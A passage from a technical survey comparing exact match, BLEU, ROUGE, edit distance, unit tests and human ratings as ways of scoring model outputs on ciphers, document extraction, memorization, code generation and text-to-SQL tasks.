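| English words, answer only | 11% | 0.444 |
| Random words, answer only | 0% | 0.389 |

When GPT-4o could reply freely, changing to random words halved its accuracy but raised the error rate by only 0.04. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, the model got fewer random texts right, but its output was closer to the reference on average. Perhaps English words led it to write other plausible words, as GPT-4 did in 2023, though Musawi and Lu didn't test this.

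The error rate was the only informative measure for the weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B got nothing right at shifts of 3, 6 or 9, but their error rates on English words at a shift of 3 were 0.87 and 0.72, so the larger model came closer to the correct answers.

All three studies measure partial credit by edit distance rather than BLEU or ROUGE, so they give only indirect evidence about overlap metrics. However, character-level ROUGE-L F1 can never be lower than Levenshtein similarity, because every character of the longer text outside the longest common subsequence requires at least one edit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would therefore have a ROUGE-L of at least 0.926 on SwapPairs, even though it failed to solve that cipher 93 percent of the time.

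These accuracies are out of date, since the newest of the models appeared between late 2024 and January 2025. Models were already improving: GPT-4 could decode only three common shifts in 2023, while GPT-4o decoded 80 percent of Musawi and Lu's English texts at a shift of 6. As models get more ciphers right, their remaining errors may well become smaller, and partial credit would then distinguish the models even less.

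### Fields extracted from documents

Businesses use language models to copy values from documents into databases, and many of those values are identifiers. In *AgenticIE*, Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025) built a system for Declarations of Performance, the documents in which manufacturers certify the properties of construction products under EU law. They labeled 80 documents in English and German with fields such as the declaration number, the manufacturer and the product's reaction to fire.

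They scored each value by exact match, BLEU and ROUGE-L, but their main result is a ROUGE score of 0.783, compared with 0.703 for GPT-4o given the text and 0.608 for GPT-4o given page images. By itself, a score of 0.783 could mean that 78 percent of the values were right and the rest completely wrong, or that every value was slightly wrong.

In the European fire classes, "B-s1,d0" describes a product that gives off little smoke, and "B-s3,d0" describes one with no limit on smoke. The difference matters to the architect who uses the data, but if a tokenizer splits at punctuation and discards it, the two strings share two of their three tokens and ROUGE-L is 0.67.

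The normalization is also questionable for some fields. Colakoglu and colleagues lowercased all values and replaced the German for "not applicable" with the German for "not specified". The first means that a requirement doesn't concern the product, and the second means that the manufacturer gave no value. A system that confuses them is therefore scored as correct even by exact match.

Other scoring choices affect what the average means. A field that the system missed counts as 0, which is sensible, but a field that it invented doesn't affect the score. When the document lacks the information a question asks for, the correct answer is an empty string. If the system also returns an empty string, exact match is 1, but ROUGE's precision and recall are both 0/0, so the score depends on the software. Partial credit is easier to defend for a value such as a manufacturer's address, which can vary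 harmlessly, than for a declaration number.

### Copies of training text

Exact match can be too strict even when there is only one reference string. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can infringe copyright or expose private information. The usual test gives a model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the same tokens, so the test misses a memorized passage if the model changes one comma.

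In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much exact matching misses. They first counted a passage as extractable if a model had a probability of at least 0.001 of producing its exact continuation, then applied the same threshold to any continuation within a small edit distance. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, 1.42 percent of passages were extractable exactly and 2.57 percent when near copies counted.

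In one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produced the exact continuation with a probability of 0.143. Two near copies had probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, so the chance of getting one of the three was 0.358. Adding up the probabilities of all near copies is impossible in practice, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced. Cooper and colleagues instead kept about 20 of the most probable partial continuations at each step, then added up the probabilities of the finished ones that were close enough. This sum is a lower bound on the true probability.

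This supports allowing some errors, but not necessarily using BLEU to measure them. A BLEU threshold and an edit-distance threshold would accept different outputs as copies. Suppose a passage has 50 different tokens, and one evaluator allows up to five edits while another requires a BLEU score of at least 0.75. If the output has five wrong tokens in a row in the middle, BLEU is 0.86 and both evaluators accept it. If the same five errors are spread out, BLEU falls to 0.73 and only the edit-distance evaluator accepts it. If the model swaps the two halves of the passage, the edit distance is 50 but BLEU is 0.97, so only the BLEU evaluator accepts it.

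How much difference a test should tolerate depends on the harm. A novel with a few changed words is still a copy of the novel, but a leaked phone number with one wrong digit is a different number, so exact match is the better test for that part of the text.

### When exact match measures formatting

The most serious objection to exact match is that it can measure whether a model followed the formatting instructions instead of whether it knew the answer. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on English questions and their Bengali translations. The prompt specified the form of the answer, and a reply counted as correct only if it began with the expected answer after some normalization. They also recorded how often a reply did not begin with a valid answer, and had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the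 reference.

On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions in English, Mistral 7B scored 0.048 by exact match and 0.678 according to the judge. In 91.4 percent of its replies, the opening words were not a valid answer. DeepSeek-R1 70B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the highest English score from the judge (0.935) and one of the lowest by exact match (0.458). Its exact-match score was higher in Bengali than in English because it broke the format more often in English.

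The remedy is to separate reading the answer from scoring it. The exact-match score is a product of two numbers:

exact match = share of replies with a readable answer × accuracy among those replies

For Mistral 7B the first number is 0.086, so the second is 0.048/0.086, or about 0.56. This is much closer to the judge's 0.678, although the few readable replies may not be typical. For DeepSeek-R1 70B the same division gives about 0.91. Reporting both numbers makes it clear that Mistral 7B's main problem was its format, which readers can't tell from the single score of 0.048.

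Bhowmik and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of format errors next to accuracy. When that rate was below 5 percent in both English and Bengali, exact match and the judge differed by no more than 0.05 on the gap between the two languages. When it was above 10 percent in either language, they differed by 0.09 to 0.24.

Their version of exact match checks only whether the reply starts with the reference, so it can also be too lenient. Taken literally, it would accept "120" when the reference is "12". A safer method is to extract the whole answer by a rule fixed before the test, then require it to equal the reference. Musawi and Lu extracted answers by hand from GPT-4o's free-form replies, and a program can do the same if the prompt asks the model to put its final answer between two markers.

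Replacing exact match with a judge creates new errors. On the English version of HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best continuation of a short text, seven models scored 0.583 to 0.905 by exact match but only 0.352 to 0.423 by the judge. Five of the seven made almost no format errors, so formatting can't explain the gap. Bhowmik and colleagues suspect that the judge rejected correct answers that consisted only of an option label. A judge is also unnecessary for encoded strings, because software can compare them character by character without mistakes.

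Whether a format error should count as a failure depends on whether a person or a program receives the output. If a model replies "The encoding is SGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=", a person can copy the string and use it, but a program that passes the whole reply to a decoder will get an error or the wrong bytes.

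## Program code: overlap scores against tests and human judgment

Unlike an encoded string, which has one correct form, a programming task can have thousands of correct solutions, so exact match rejects many programs that work. Evaluators can instead run a program or ask a programmer to read it, and several studies have compared the results with scores from BLEU, ROUGE or a newer substitute. In these studies, overlap scores were poor at telling a right program from a wrong one, although they sometimes ranked whole systems better than their critics suggest.

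### Functional correctness and pass@k

For a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, a unit test might supply [1, 2, 3] and require [2, 3, 4]. A program counts as functionally correct if it passes every test for its task. Chen and colleagues introduced the HumanEval benchmark alongside Codex, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They argue that programmers judge code in much the same way, since most projects require new code to pass tests.

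A language model can write a different program each time it gets the same problem, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests, depends on k. An evaluator could generate k programs per problem and count the problems solved, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of programs, n, counted the c programs that passed, and calculated

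pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

for each problem, then averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. They used n = 200.

Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two pass. The five programs form 10 pairs, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, which is 0.4. Calculating pass@2 as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 gives an estimate that is too low on average, because it allows the same program to count as both attempts.

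Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different scores at higher k. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another gets five of ten attempts right on every problem. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first model's pass@2 is still 0.5 while the second's is 0.78, so a paper has to state k.

A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the program that works. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7 percent of the HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one program passed for 77.5 percent of the problems. When Chen and colleagues chose the program with the highest average probability per token under the model, without looking at the test results, the chosen program passed for 44.5 percent of the problems.

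### Right and wrong programs with similar BLEU scores

Chen and colleagues also computed the BLEU score of every program that the 12-billion-parameter Codex wrote for HumanEval. For each problem, they compared the scores of programs that passed with those that failed. The scores overlapped considerably, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Differences in length or difficulty between problems can't explain this, because each comparison was within a single problem. They published charts for only four randomly chosen problems and gave no overall correlation, so their result shows that BLEU doesn't cleanly separate right programs from wrong ones, but not how closely it tracks correctness.

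*Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison using code that depends on software libraries. It introduced ODEX, a benchmark of 945 questions from an online programming forum, with 1,707 tests and 79 libraries. Programs that passed the tests had almost the same average BLEU score as programs that failed, and four other metrics, including ROUGE and CodeBLEU, gave similar results.

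Wang and colleagues then used the five metrics to rank three versions of Codex. The rankings did not fully match the order by test results, and where they did, the gaps in score were mostly out of proportion to those in accuracy. On the English questions, the three versions had pass@1 scores of 31.9, 33.6 and 47.2 percent, so the second led the first by 1.7 points and the third led the second by 13.6. BLEU and ROUGE followed the pass rates more closely than two of the other metrics did. Three models from one family are too few to show how often a ranking would be wrong.

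Program repair gives overlap metrics their hardest case, because the faulty input already resembles the answer. In *FixEval*, Haque, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) collected failed submissions to programming contests and paired each with the same user's later, accepted program. They trained two models, PLBART and CodeT5, to repair the failures. They also scored a baseline that returned each faulty program unchanged. In some runs the model also saw the contest's verdict, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". These are the results for Java:

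| Method | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Exact match | pass@1 | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty program, unchanged | 80.3 | 75.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| PLBART | 58.5 | 57.2 | 0.5% | 7.5% | 39.9% |
| PLBART with verdict | 59.8 | 58.6 | 1.5% | 8.4% | 43.9% |
| CodeT5 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 3.0% | 8.7% | 41.0% |
| CodeT5 with verdict | 62.5 | 63.7 | 2.5% | 10.9% | 45.0% |

The baseline leaves every program unchanged and so repairs nothing, yet it scores at least 17 BLEU points higher than either model. CodeBLEU scores and compilation rates also wrongly favor the baseline. The unchanged programs compiled 90 percent of the time, compared with at most 64 percent for the models' programs.

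Among the four rows for real models, though, BLEU and pass@1 give the same order. Exact match gives a different one, because telling CodeT5 the verdict raised its pass@1 but lowered its exact-match accuracy. On the Python programs, BLEU reversed two of the six pairs, both less than half a percentage point apart on pass@1. BLEU was therefore a reasonable guide to which of these models was better, but it failed completely on a method that exploits the similarity between input and answer. However, Haque and colleagues computed the similarity scores on the whole test set and ran tests on only two randomly chosen program pairs per problem.

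The last column of the table shows that partial credit can mislead even when it comes from tests. Unrepaired programs passed 38 percent of their tests on average, and the programs CodeT5 produced without the verdict passed 41 percent. A developer who looked only at this average would hardly notice that CodeT5 had repaired anything. When Chen and colleagues tested Codex on contest problems, they counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

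### Translations that work but don't match

Translation between programming languages resembles the task Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for. In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) trained a model called TransCoder to translate functions between C++, Java and Python. They compared each translation with a reference that used a similar algorithm. They also ran both on the same inputs and counted the translation as correct if its output was the same as the reference's for every input. The last column of this table shows the number of exact matches divided by the number of correct translations.

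| Translation | BLEU | Equal to the reference | Correct by tests | Share of correct translations that equal the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 97.0 | 24.7% | 80.9% | 31% |
| C++ to Java | 85.4 | 3.1% | 60.9% | 5% |
| C++ to Python | 70.1 | 6.7% | 44.5% | 15% |
| Java to Python | 68.1 | 3.7% | 35.0% | 11% |
| Python to C++ | 65.4 | 4.9% | 32.2% | 15% |
| Python to Java | 64.6 | 0.8% | 24.7% | 3% |

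When TransCoder translated C++ to Java, only about one correct translation in 20 matched the reference exactly. An evaluator using exact match would have concluded that TransCoder almost never worked, when three in five of its translations were correct. Exact match also ranks C++ to Java fifth of the six translation directions, although that direction had the second-highest accuracy.

In Lachaux and colleagues' table, BLEU ranks the six translation directions in the same order as the tests do, and the correlation between the two columns is about 0.98. This doesn't support their conclusion that BLEU "does not correlate well with the computational accuracy", which is their name for correctness by tests. Their claim that BLEU is relatively flat is better supported, because the four hardest directions differ by 5.5 points on BLEU and 19.8 points on accuracy. A reader also can't tell from a BLEU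 score of 85.4 that 39 percent of the translations are wrong.

BLEU probably does well here because the comparison involves a single model on tasks of very different difficulty. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* tested systems that translate Java into C# and found BLEU much less reliable for individual methods. The researchers drew 375 translated methods per system from 34,209 method pairs. A developer with more than eight years of experience in both languages scored each translation from 0 (useless) to 4 (functionally identical to the reference). The rank correlation between BLEU and these scores averaged 0.58 across the three systems (0.52, 0.57 and 0.66).

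However, the scale measures usefulness as well as correctness, because a wrong translation got 3 if the developer was willing to fix it and 1 if not. The correlations therefore reflect both, and they depend on one person's opinion.

In the same study, the researchers used a method from Callison-Burch and colleagues to rearrange blocks of one system's translations without changing the BLEU score. The average human score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88 for the original translations and 0.62 for the rearranged ones. (The paper elsewhere gives 0.91 for the originals, which would widen the gap.) The rearranged code was often nonsense, for example with a method's name moved to its last line. No real system would write such code, so the result shows how much damage can leave a BLEU score unchanged, but not how often two real systems get the same score.

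The study's proposed replacement, RUBY, compares programs as graphs of how their parts depend on each other. Graph similarity correlated with the developer's scores at 0.82 to 0.93. But software can build such a graph only if the code is sufficiently well formed, which was true of 75 of the 375 translations from one system and at most 239 from the others. Without a graph, RUBY compares syntax trees, or plain text if the code doesn't parse. Its average correlation over all translations was 0.78, a clear improvement on BLEU, but RUBY is still a similarity score and can give a wrong program a high value.

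### Human labels for assembly and Python

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) has the most detailed comparison with human judgment, covering 23 metrics. The researchers trained two models to write short pieces of code from English descriptions, in Python and in assembly, the language closest to a processor's own instructions. One was CodeBERT, already trained on millions of lines of code, and the other was an older type of neural network without that earlier training. The metrics included BLEU at four n-gram lengths, five kinds of ROUGE with precision, recall and F1 for each, exact match, edit distance, and whether the code compiled.

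Several of the researchers independently judged whether each output did what the description asked, then discussed their disagreements. They did not use the reference, so they could accept an output that looked completely different from it. They judged 53 percent of the assembly outputs and 59 percent of the Python outputs correct. The metrics' averages for the same outputs ranged from 0.17 to 0.87 for assembly and from 0.05 to 0.91 for Python, so the choice of metric could make these models look almost hopeless or nearly perfect.

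The table gives each metric's score for correct and wrong outputs, then its correlation (Pearson's r) with the human labels for the older model and for CodeBERT. BLEU-1 counts only single tokens, BLEU-4 is the usual version, and the edit-distance score is 1 for identical strings.

| Metric | Assembly, correct / wrong | Python, correct / wrong | r for assembly | r for Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
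| Exact match | 0.79 / 0 | 0.43 / 0 | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.42, 0.54 |
| Edit distance | 0.96 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.72, 0.68 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.92 / 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.69, 0.66 | 0.50, 0.49 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.44 | 0.72, 0.66 | 0.43, 0.48 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.81 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.13 | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.09 |
| ROUGE-4 F1 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.15, 0.10 |
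| Compiles | 1.00 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.79 | 0.35, 0.47 | 0.36, 0.38 |

Wrong assembly code scored about 0.5 on ROUGE-L and 0.39 on BLEU-4. One task was to clear the register EDX (a register is a small storage slot in the processor) and put 5 in its lowest byte, DL. An incorrect snippet that used BL instead, which is part of a different register, scored 0.86 on ROUGE-L. A correct snippet that copied one register into another in two steps, through the processor's stack, scored 0.25 on ROUGE-L and 0.11 on BLEU-4.

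Exact match had the highest correlation of all 23 metrics for assembly, and edit distance had the highest for Python. Exact match never accepted a wrong output, but it rejected 21 percent of the correct assembly and 57 percent of the correct Python. Those misses account for nearly all of the difference between the two languages. If q is the share of outputs that are correct and s is the share of correct outputs that equal the reference, the correlation between exact match and correctness is

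r = √(s × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − s × q))

This gives 0.80 for assembly and 0.49 for Python, close to the values that Liguori and colleagues measured.

Assembly has fewer ways than Python to write the same thing. An instruction usually consists of an operation, a destination and sometimes a source, so a correct snippet often has to match the reference exactly. Exceptions include "jz" and "je", two names for the same conditional jump. The small vocabulary also makes wrong code look right, since "jz" and "jnz" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. Python offers more choices of name, expression and structure, and the Python snippets were longer, at about 12 tokens on average compared with five for assembly.

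Edit distance probably leads for Python because many harmless differences are only a few characters long. The researchers accepted "for bytes in encoder:" where the reference had "for byte in encoder:", and the edit-distance score was 0.95. Whether the line works in a full program depends on whether later lines use the same name. The researchers also attribute the lead to hexadecimal numbers, where one wrong character loses a whole token on ROUGE but barely lowers the edit-distance score. That can't explain the lead, because a number with one wrong character is usually an error and should lower the edit-distance score more than it does. Even a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation in the labels unexplained.

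BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 did poorly partly because many snippets are short. When a model reproduced "add EAX, EBX" perfectly, ROUGE-4 was 0 because the snippet has no run of four tokens. BLEU-4 seems to have the same problem. In the table, its scores for correct and wrong assembly differ by 0.42. With labels this evenly balanced, any score between 0 and 1 with that gap should have a correlation of at least about 0.42, but the reported correlations are half that. The researchers probably pooled the n-gram counts for the table but scored each snippet separately for the correlations, which gave many short snippets scores near 0. BLEU-4 might therefore do better on longer programs.

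Liguori and colleagues also looked for the metric whose average came closest to the share of correct outputs. For assembly this was ROUGE-2 F1, whose average of 0.53 equalled the share that humans judged correct. The match is a coincidence, because ROUGE-2 scored correct snippets too low (0.74 on average) and wrong ones too high (0.28), and the two errors cancelled. They would not have cancelled for a different model with more correct outputs.

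The best metric also changes with the data. *Out of the BLEU* had found ROUGE-L among the best for general Python code, so edit distance, which did best here, may not do best on other programs. Liguori and colleagues conclude that no metric suits every task, and call for automatic ways to check what the code does.

### Whether embeddings repair the fault

Newer metrics compare tokens by their embeddings instead of requiring exact matches. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a token and its context. BERTScore finds the most similar reference token for each candidate token and averages the similarities to get a form of precision. It does the reverse for recall and combines the two into an F1 score. CodeBERTScore uses a network trained on code and ignores punctuation. In principle, such a metric can score two different names as similar when they play the same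 role.

The results so far are disappointing for correctness. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The embedding metrics had a correlation of only 0.16 with whether a program passed its tests. On MBPP, models that failed almost every problem still got high scores:

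| Model | Problems solved | BLEU | BERTScore | CodeBERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 61.9% | 0.317 | 0.910 | 0.857 |
| StarChat2 15B | 53.3% | 0.151 | 0.893 | 0.807 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 49.4% | 0.085 | 0.861 | 0.749 |
| CodeLLaMA 13B | 2.7% | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.755 |
| WizardCoder 13B | 1.2% | 0.036 | 0.861 | 0.752 |

CodeGemma solved about half of the problems, but it has a lower CodeBERTScore than two models that solved almost none. BLEU does rank CodeGemma above both. StarChat2 solved about 20 times as many problems as CodeLLaMA, but their BERTScores differ by only 0.025.

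A plausible reason is that "==" and "!=" occur in the same kinds of expression, so a network that learns from context gives them similar embeddings. Similar embeddings help the metric match synonyms but hide an error that reverses a condition. Averaging also dilutes a single bad match, as it does in ROUGE.

The same paper reports a much higher correlation, 0.72, between the embedding metrics and "editing effort", measured as edit similarity (another name for the Levenshtein similarity used in the cipher experiments). The correlation therefore shows that two ways of comparing a program with its reference agree, not that a programmer would need less time to correct the code.

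### Wrong code that programmers want

The best defence of similarity scores is that a program can be useful without being correct. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, asked 49 professional programmers to rate five models' solutions to HumanEval problems, and analyzed the answers of 46. Each programmer saw the problem, its tests, the reference solution and a model's program. They rated how accurate the model's program was, how useful it would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct.

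Usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with ease of correction and 0.87 with accuracy. Of the 213 programs that failed their tests, the programmers rated 90 (42 percent) at least "somewhat useful". In one example, a function that counts even and odd digits got no credit under pass@1 because it didn't handle the minus sign of a negative number, although a call to Python's absolute-value function was enough to fix it.

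The 42 percent figure would probably be lower in ordinary use. Dibia and colleagues chose two thirds of their problems from cases where the tests and edit similarity disagreed for the largest model, and half of those were failures that looked a lot like the reference. The raters could also compare each program with a correct one, whereas a programmer at work has no reference solution and may not notice an easily fixed error.

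Even by this standard, tests did better than similarity scores. Passing the tests had a correlation of 0.62 with usefulness, compared with 0.48 for edit similarity and 0.36 for BLEU. Tests also predicted how much effort a program would take to correct better than edit similarity did, even though edit similarity counts the characters a programmer would have to change. Only two of the 77 programs that passed were rated below "somewhat useful".

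Similarity did add information about the failures. Programs that failed and also looked unlike the reference tended to get low ratings, while the ratings of failures that resembled it varied widely. Dibia and colleagues therefore combined the two measures:

combined score = 1 if the program passes, otherwise its edit similarity

The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, higher than either measure alone. It suits a tool that suggests code to a programmer who will check it. It is unsuitable for code that runs without review because, like the overlap metrics, it can give wrong code a high score. The line that tests whether a number is even instead of odd differs from its reference in one character out of 19, so its combined score is 0.95, almost as high as a correct program's.

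Much of the dispute over metrics comes from treating these measures as rivals for the same job. They measure different things:

| Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Exact match | The program has the same text as the reference |
| BLEU or ROUGE | The program shares many tokens or token sequences with the reference |
| Edit similarity | Few character changes would turn the program into the reference |
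| Compilation | The program obeys the rules of the language |
| Unit tests | The program gives the right results on the tested inputs |
| Programmers' ratings | Programmers consider the program correct or useful, depending on the instructions |

### What tests miss

Tests check a program on a few inputs, and it may fail on others. In Python, "count % 2 == 1" correctly checks whether a whole number is odd. A model translating this line into Java might leave it unchanged. But in Java the remainder of −3 divided by 2 is −1, so the translated line treats negative odd numbers as even. It still passes every test that uses only positive numbers.

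Suppose a program gives a wrong result on 10 percent of inputs, and an evaluator picks test inputs at random. The program passes all t tests with probability 0.9^t. That is 73 percent for three tests, the average in MBPP, 43 percent for eight, about the average in HumanEval, and 7 percent for 25, the average in FixEval. People who write tests usually include difficult cases, so the real chance that a faulty program passes may be lower, but a fault that appears only on rare inputs can escape even many tests. HumanEval+, a later extension of HumanEval, has better test coverage.

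More tests don't help if they all miss the same fault. For example, the automatic check failed to catch Huang and colleagues' concurrent programs whose threads never interacted. A benchmark may also omit whole parts of a language. *The test set for the TransCoder system* (2020) points out that the system's accuracy is unknown for programs that use features missing from the test set.

Tests can also reject correct programs. If a description doesn't say whether a list should be in order, a test that requires one order can fail a valid solution. Chen and colleagues ran into this when they collected practice problems for training Codex. They had the model write 100 programs for each problem and discarded the problem if none passed, since it was either ambiguous or too hard. This filter may have removed difficult problems along with the ambiguous ones.

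Some tasks need special rules before a test can be fair. FixEval accepts decimal numbers within a small tolerance of the expected value and excludes problems with many equally valid answers. For ODEX, Wang and colleagues replaced real web requests with simulated ones, because a website might change or be unavailable. When a task asks for random numbers between 3 and 5, the test checks only that every number is in that range. The effort of writing such tests is one reason ODEX has fewer than two tests per question.

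Testers must also decide whether a slow program counts as wrong, and the answer depends on the task. With up to 1,000 attempts, Codex solved 3.2 percent of the hardest group in a set of contest problems. The figure rose to 5.9 percent when Chen and colleagues also counted programs that gave no wrong answers but took more than three seconds on some tests. Because running unknown code is risky, they ran the programs in isolation, without access to other files or the network.

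Larger benchmarks have the same faults. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to judge whether models have fixed reported problems in real open-source projects. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, so they may have passed by remembering a fix, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

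A change that passes fair and thorough tests can still be hard to read, be insecure, or duplicate code the project already has. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. This standard is stricter than passing tests but less objective, since two maintainers may disagree about the same change.

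## SQL, molecules, formulas and formal statements, where many strings are correct

Database queries, molecules, mathematical formulas and formal theorems, like programs, can be written correctly in many ways. Their notations have strict rules about meaning, so software can compare what two strings mean. This works almost perfectly for molecules. For SQL queries and theorems, no procedure can settle every case, so evaluators have to choose whether they would rather accept some wrong outputs or reject some correct ones.

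### SQL: comparing the text of two queries

Suppose a user asks for the names of active employees in the sales department. The reference is

`SELECT name FROM Employees WHERE dept = 'Sales' AND active = 1`

A query that lists the two conditions in the other order returns the same names. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, use the two queries to illustrate how exact match rejects a correct query. A query with OR in place of AND is wrong, because it also returns inactive salespeople and active employees of every other department.

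| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the other order (correct) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0 |
| OR instead of AND (wrong) | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0 |

Both overlap metrics score the wrong query higher than the correct one that lists the conditions in reverse order. The wrong query has one wrong token out of 12, while reversing the order breaks three of the 11 bigrams and most of the longer n-grams.

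The simplest fix is to normalize both queries before comparing them. *OptiSQL* (2026) standardizes spacing and keyword capitalization, and puts conditions joined by AND into a fixed order. This accepts the reversed query and still rejects the one with OR. But it can't match equivalent queries that use different constructions. For example, to find the latest date in a table, one query can select the maximum and another can sort the dates in descending order and return the first.

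Exact set match was long the official measure of Spider, a benchmark of about 10,000 questions on 200 databases. It splits each query into clauses, such as the list of columns and the list of conditions, and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so order doesn't matter. It still rejects a query that finds the largest value with MAX when the reference finds it by sorting.

Spider's program for exact set match also accepted wrong queries. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, found that it never compared join conditions, which determine which rows of two tables belong together. It also ignored the number after LIMIT, so a query for the latest two dates matched a query for the latest one. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, ranked 21 systems with this program and with a much more careful check. Kendall's tau between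 the two rankings was 0.40, and it rose to 0.91 when they fixed the join fault.

Set match also favors systems that imitate the style of the reference queries. Ascoli and colleagues compared C3, which prompts ChatGPT without examples, with a version of RESDSQL, which was trained on Spider queries. On Spider's development set, C3's queries returned the right result 79.8 percent of the time and RESDSQL's 82.8 percent. By set match, the scores were 46.9 and 80.5 percent. The gap grew from 3 points to about 34, mostly because C3's SQL differs in style from the reference queries.

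Ascoli and colleagues proposed a replacement, Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), which parses both queries into syntax trees and rewrites them by fixed rules before comparing them. Many of the rules apply only under certain conditions. For example, `COUNT(*)` counts all rows and `COUNT(state)` counts only the rows where the state isn't missing, so the two are interchangeable only if the database forbids missing states. ETM checks this in the schema, which describes the database's tables and columns. Zhong and colleagues had listed such a pair as equivalent without stating the condition. This easy mistake explains some of the disagreement between papers about how often each metric is wrong.

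### SQL: comparing the results

Execution accuracy does not depend on how a query is written. The evaluator runs the candidate and the reference on the same database and counts the candidate as correct if the results match. In the example above, the query with OR fails unless the active employees happen to be exactly the sales staff.

Such coincidences are common in small databases. In an example from Ascoli and colleagues, a query for the names of all dogs and a query for the names of dogs under ten return the same results if the database contains no dogs aged ten or older.

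Zhong and colleagues therefore ran each query on a whole set of databases, which they call a test suite. They built it in four steps:

1. They made small changes to each reference query, such as replacing ">" with "≥", changing 34 to 33, or dropping a condition. This gave an average of 94 "neighbor" queries per reference, nearly all with a different meaning.
2. They generated 1,000 random databases for each schema, and included values from the reference query and values close to them. If the query mentions age 34, some rows have age 34 or 35.
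3. They kept a database only if it separated the reference from a neighbor that no earlier database had separated.
4. They counted a candidate as correct only if it gave the same result as the reference on every database they had kept.

On average, 42 databases per query were enough to distinguish more than 99 percent of the neighbors from the reference query. Most of the rest meant the same as the reference. Building the suite took about a week on 16 processors. Running the reference queries on it takes 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

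Zhong and colleagues then judged the older measures against test-suite accuracy on the 21 systems. The version of set match in this comparison has the join fault fixed.

| Error | Average system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Set match rejects a correct query | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Set match accepts a wrong query | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Execution on one database accepts a wrong query | 6.5% | 9.0% |

On the most complex queries, execution on one database accepted wrong queries 11 percent of the time on average and 17.6 percent for the worst system. It still ranked the systems well, with a Kendall's tau against the test-suite ranking of 0.98 over all queries and 0.82 on the most complex ones. Execution on one database takes less computation and is often good enough for choosing a system, though it overstates that system's accuracy.

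Ascoli and colleagues report much higher metric error rates when evaluating newer systems. On Spider, execution accepted wrong queries between 10 and 23 percent of the time, and set match rejected correct ones between 3 and 17.5 percent of the time. On BIRD, a harder benchmark with larger databases, set match rejected up to 28.9 percent of correct queries, partly because its parser crashed on complicated ones. The two papers also use different standards, as Ascoli and colleagues count a query as wrong if it relies on something true of the data that the schema doesn't guarantee.

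A test suite can miss differences too. A database can distinguish "younger than the average age" from "no older than the average age" only if it contains a dog of exactly the average age, which random generation rarely produces. The suite also covers every part of the reference query but not necessarily every part of the candidate. Zhong and colleagues checked 100 candidates that the suite accepted and set match rejected, and found all 100 correct, but warned that this could change once developers began to optimize for the measure.

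*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for a database on which two queries give different results, instead of testing them on random databases. The program translates both queries into logical constraints, adds the requirement that the results differ, and uses a solver to find a database that satisfies all the constraints. If one query selects rows with an id above 1 and the other selects rows with an id above 2, the solver finds a table with a single row whose id is 2. The program then runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference. The search covers databases with up to five rows per table, and when it succeeds it takes less than four seconds on average.

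Klopfenstein and colleagues applied the search to ten systems on BIRD. Each scored 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points below its execution accuracy. When they also tested every system on the databases found for the others, the top system fell from 71.3 to 57.8 percent and from first place to fourth.

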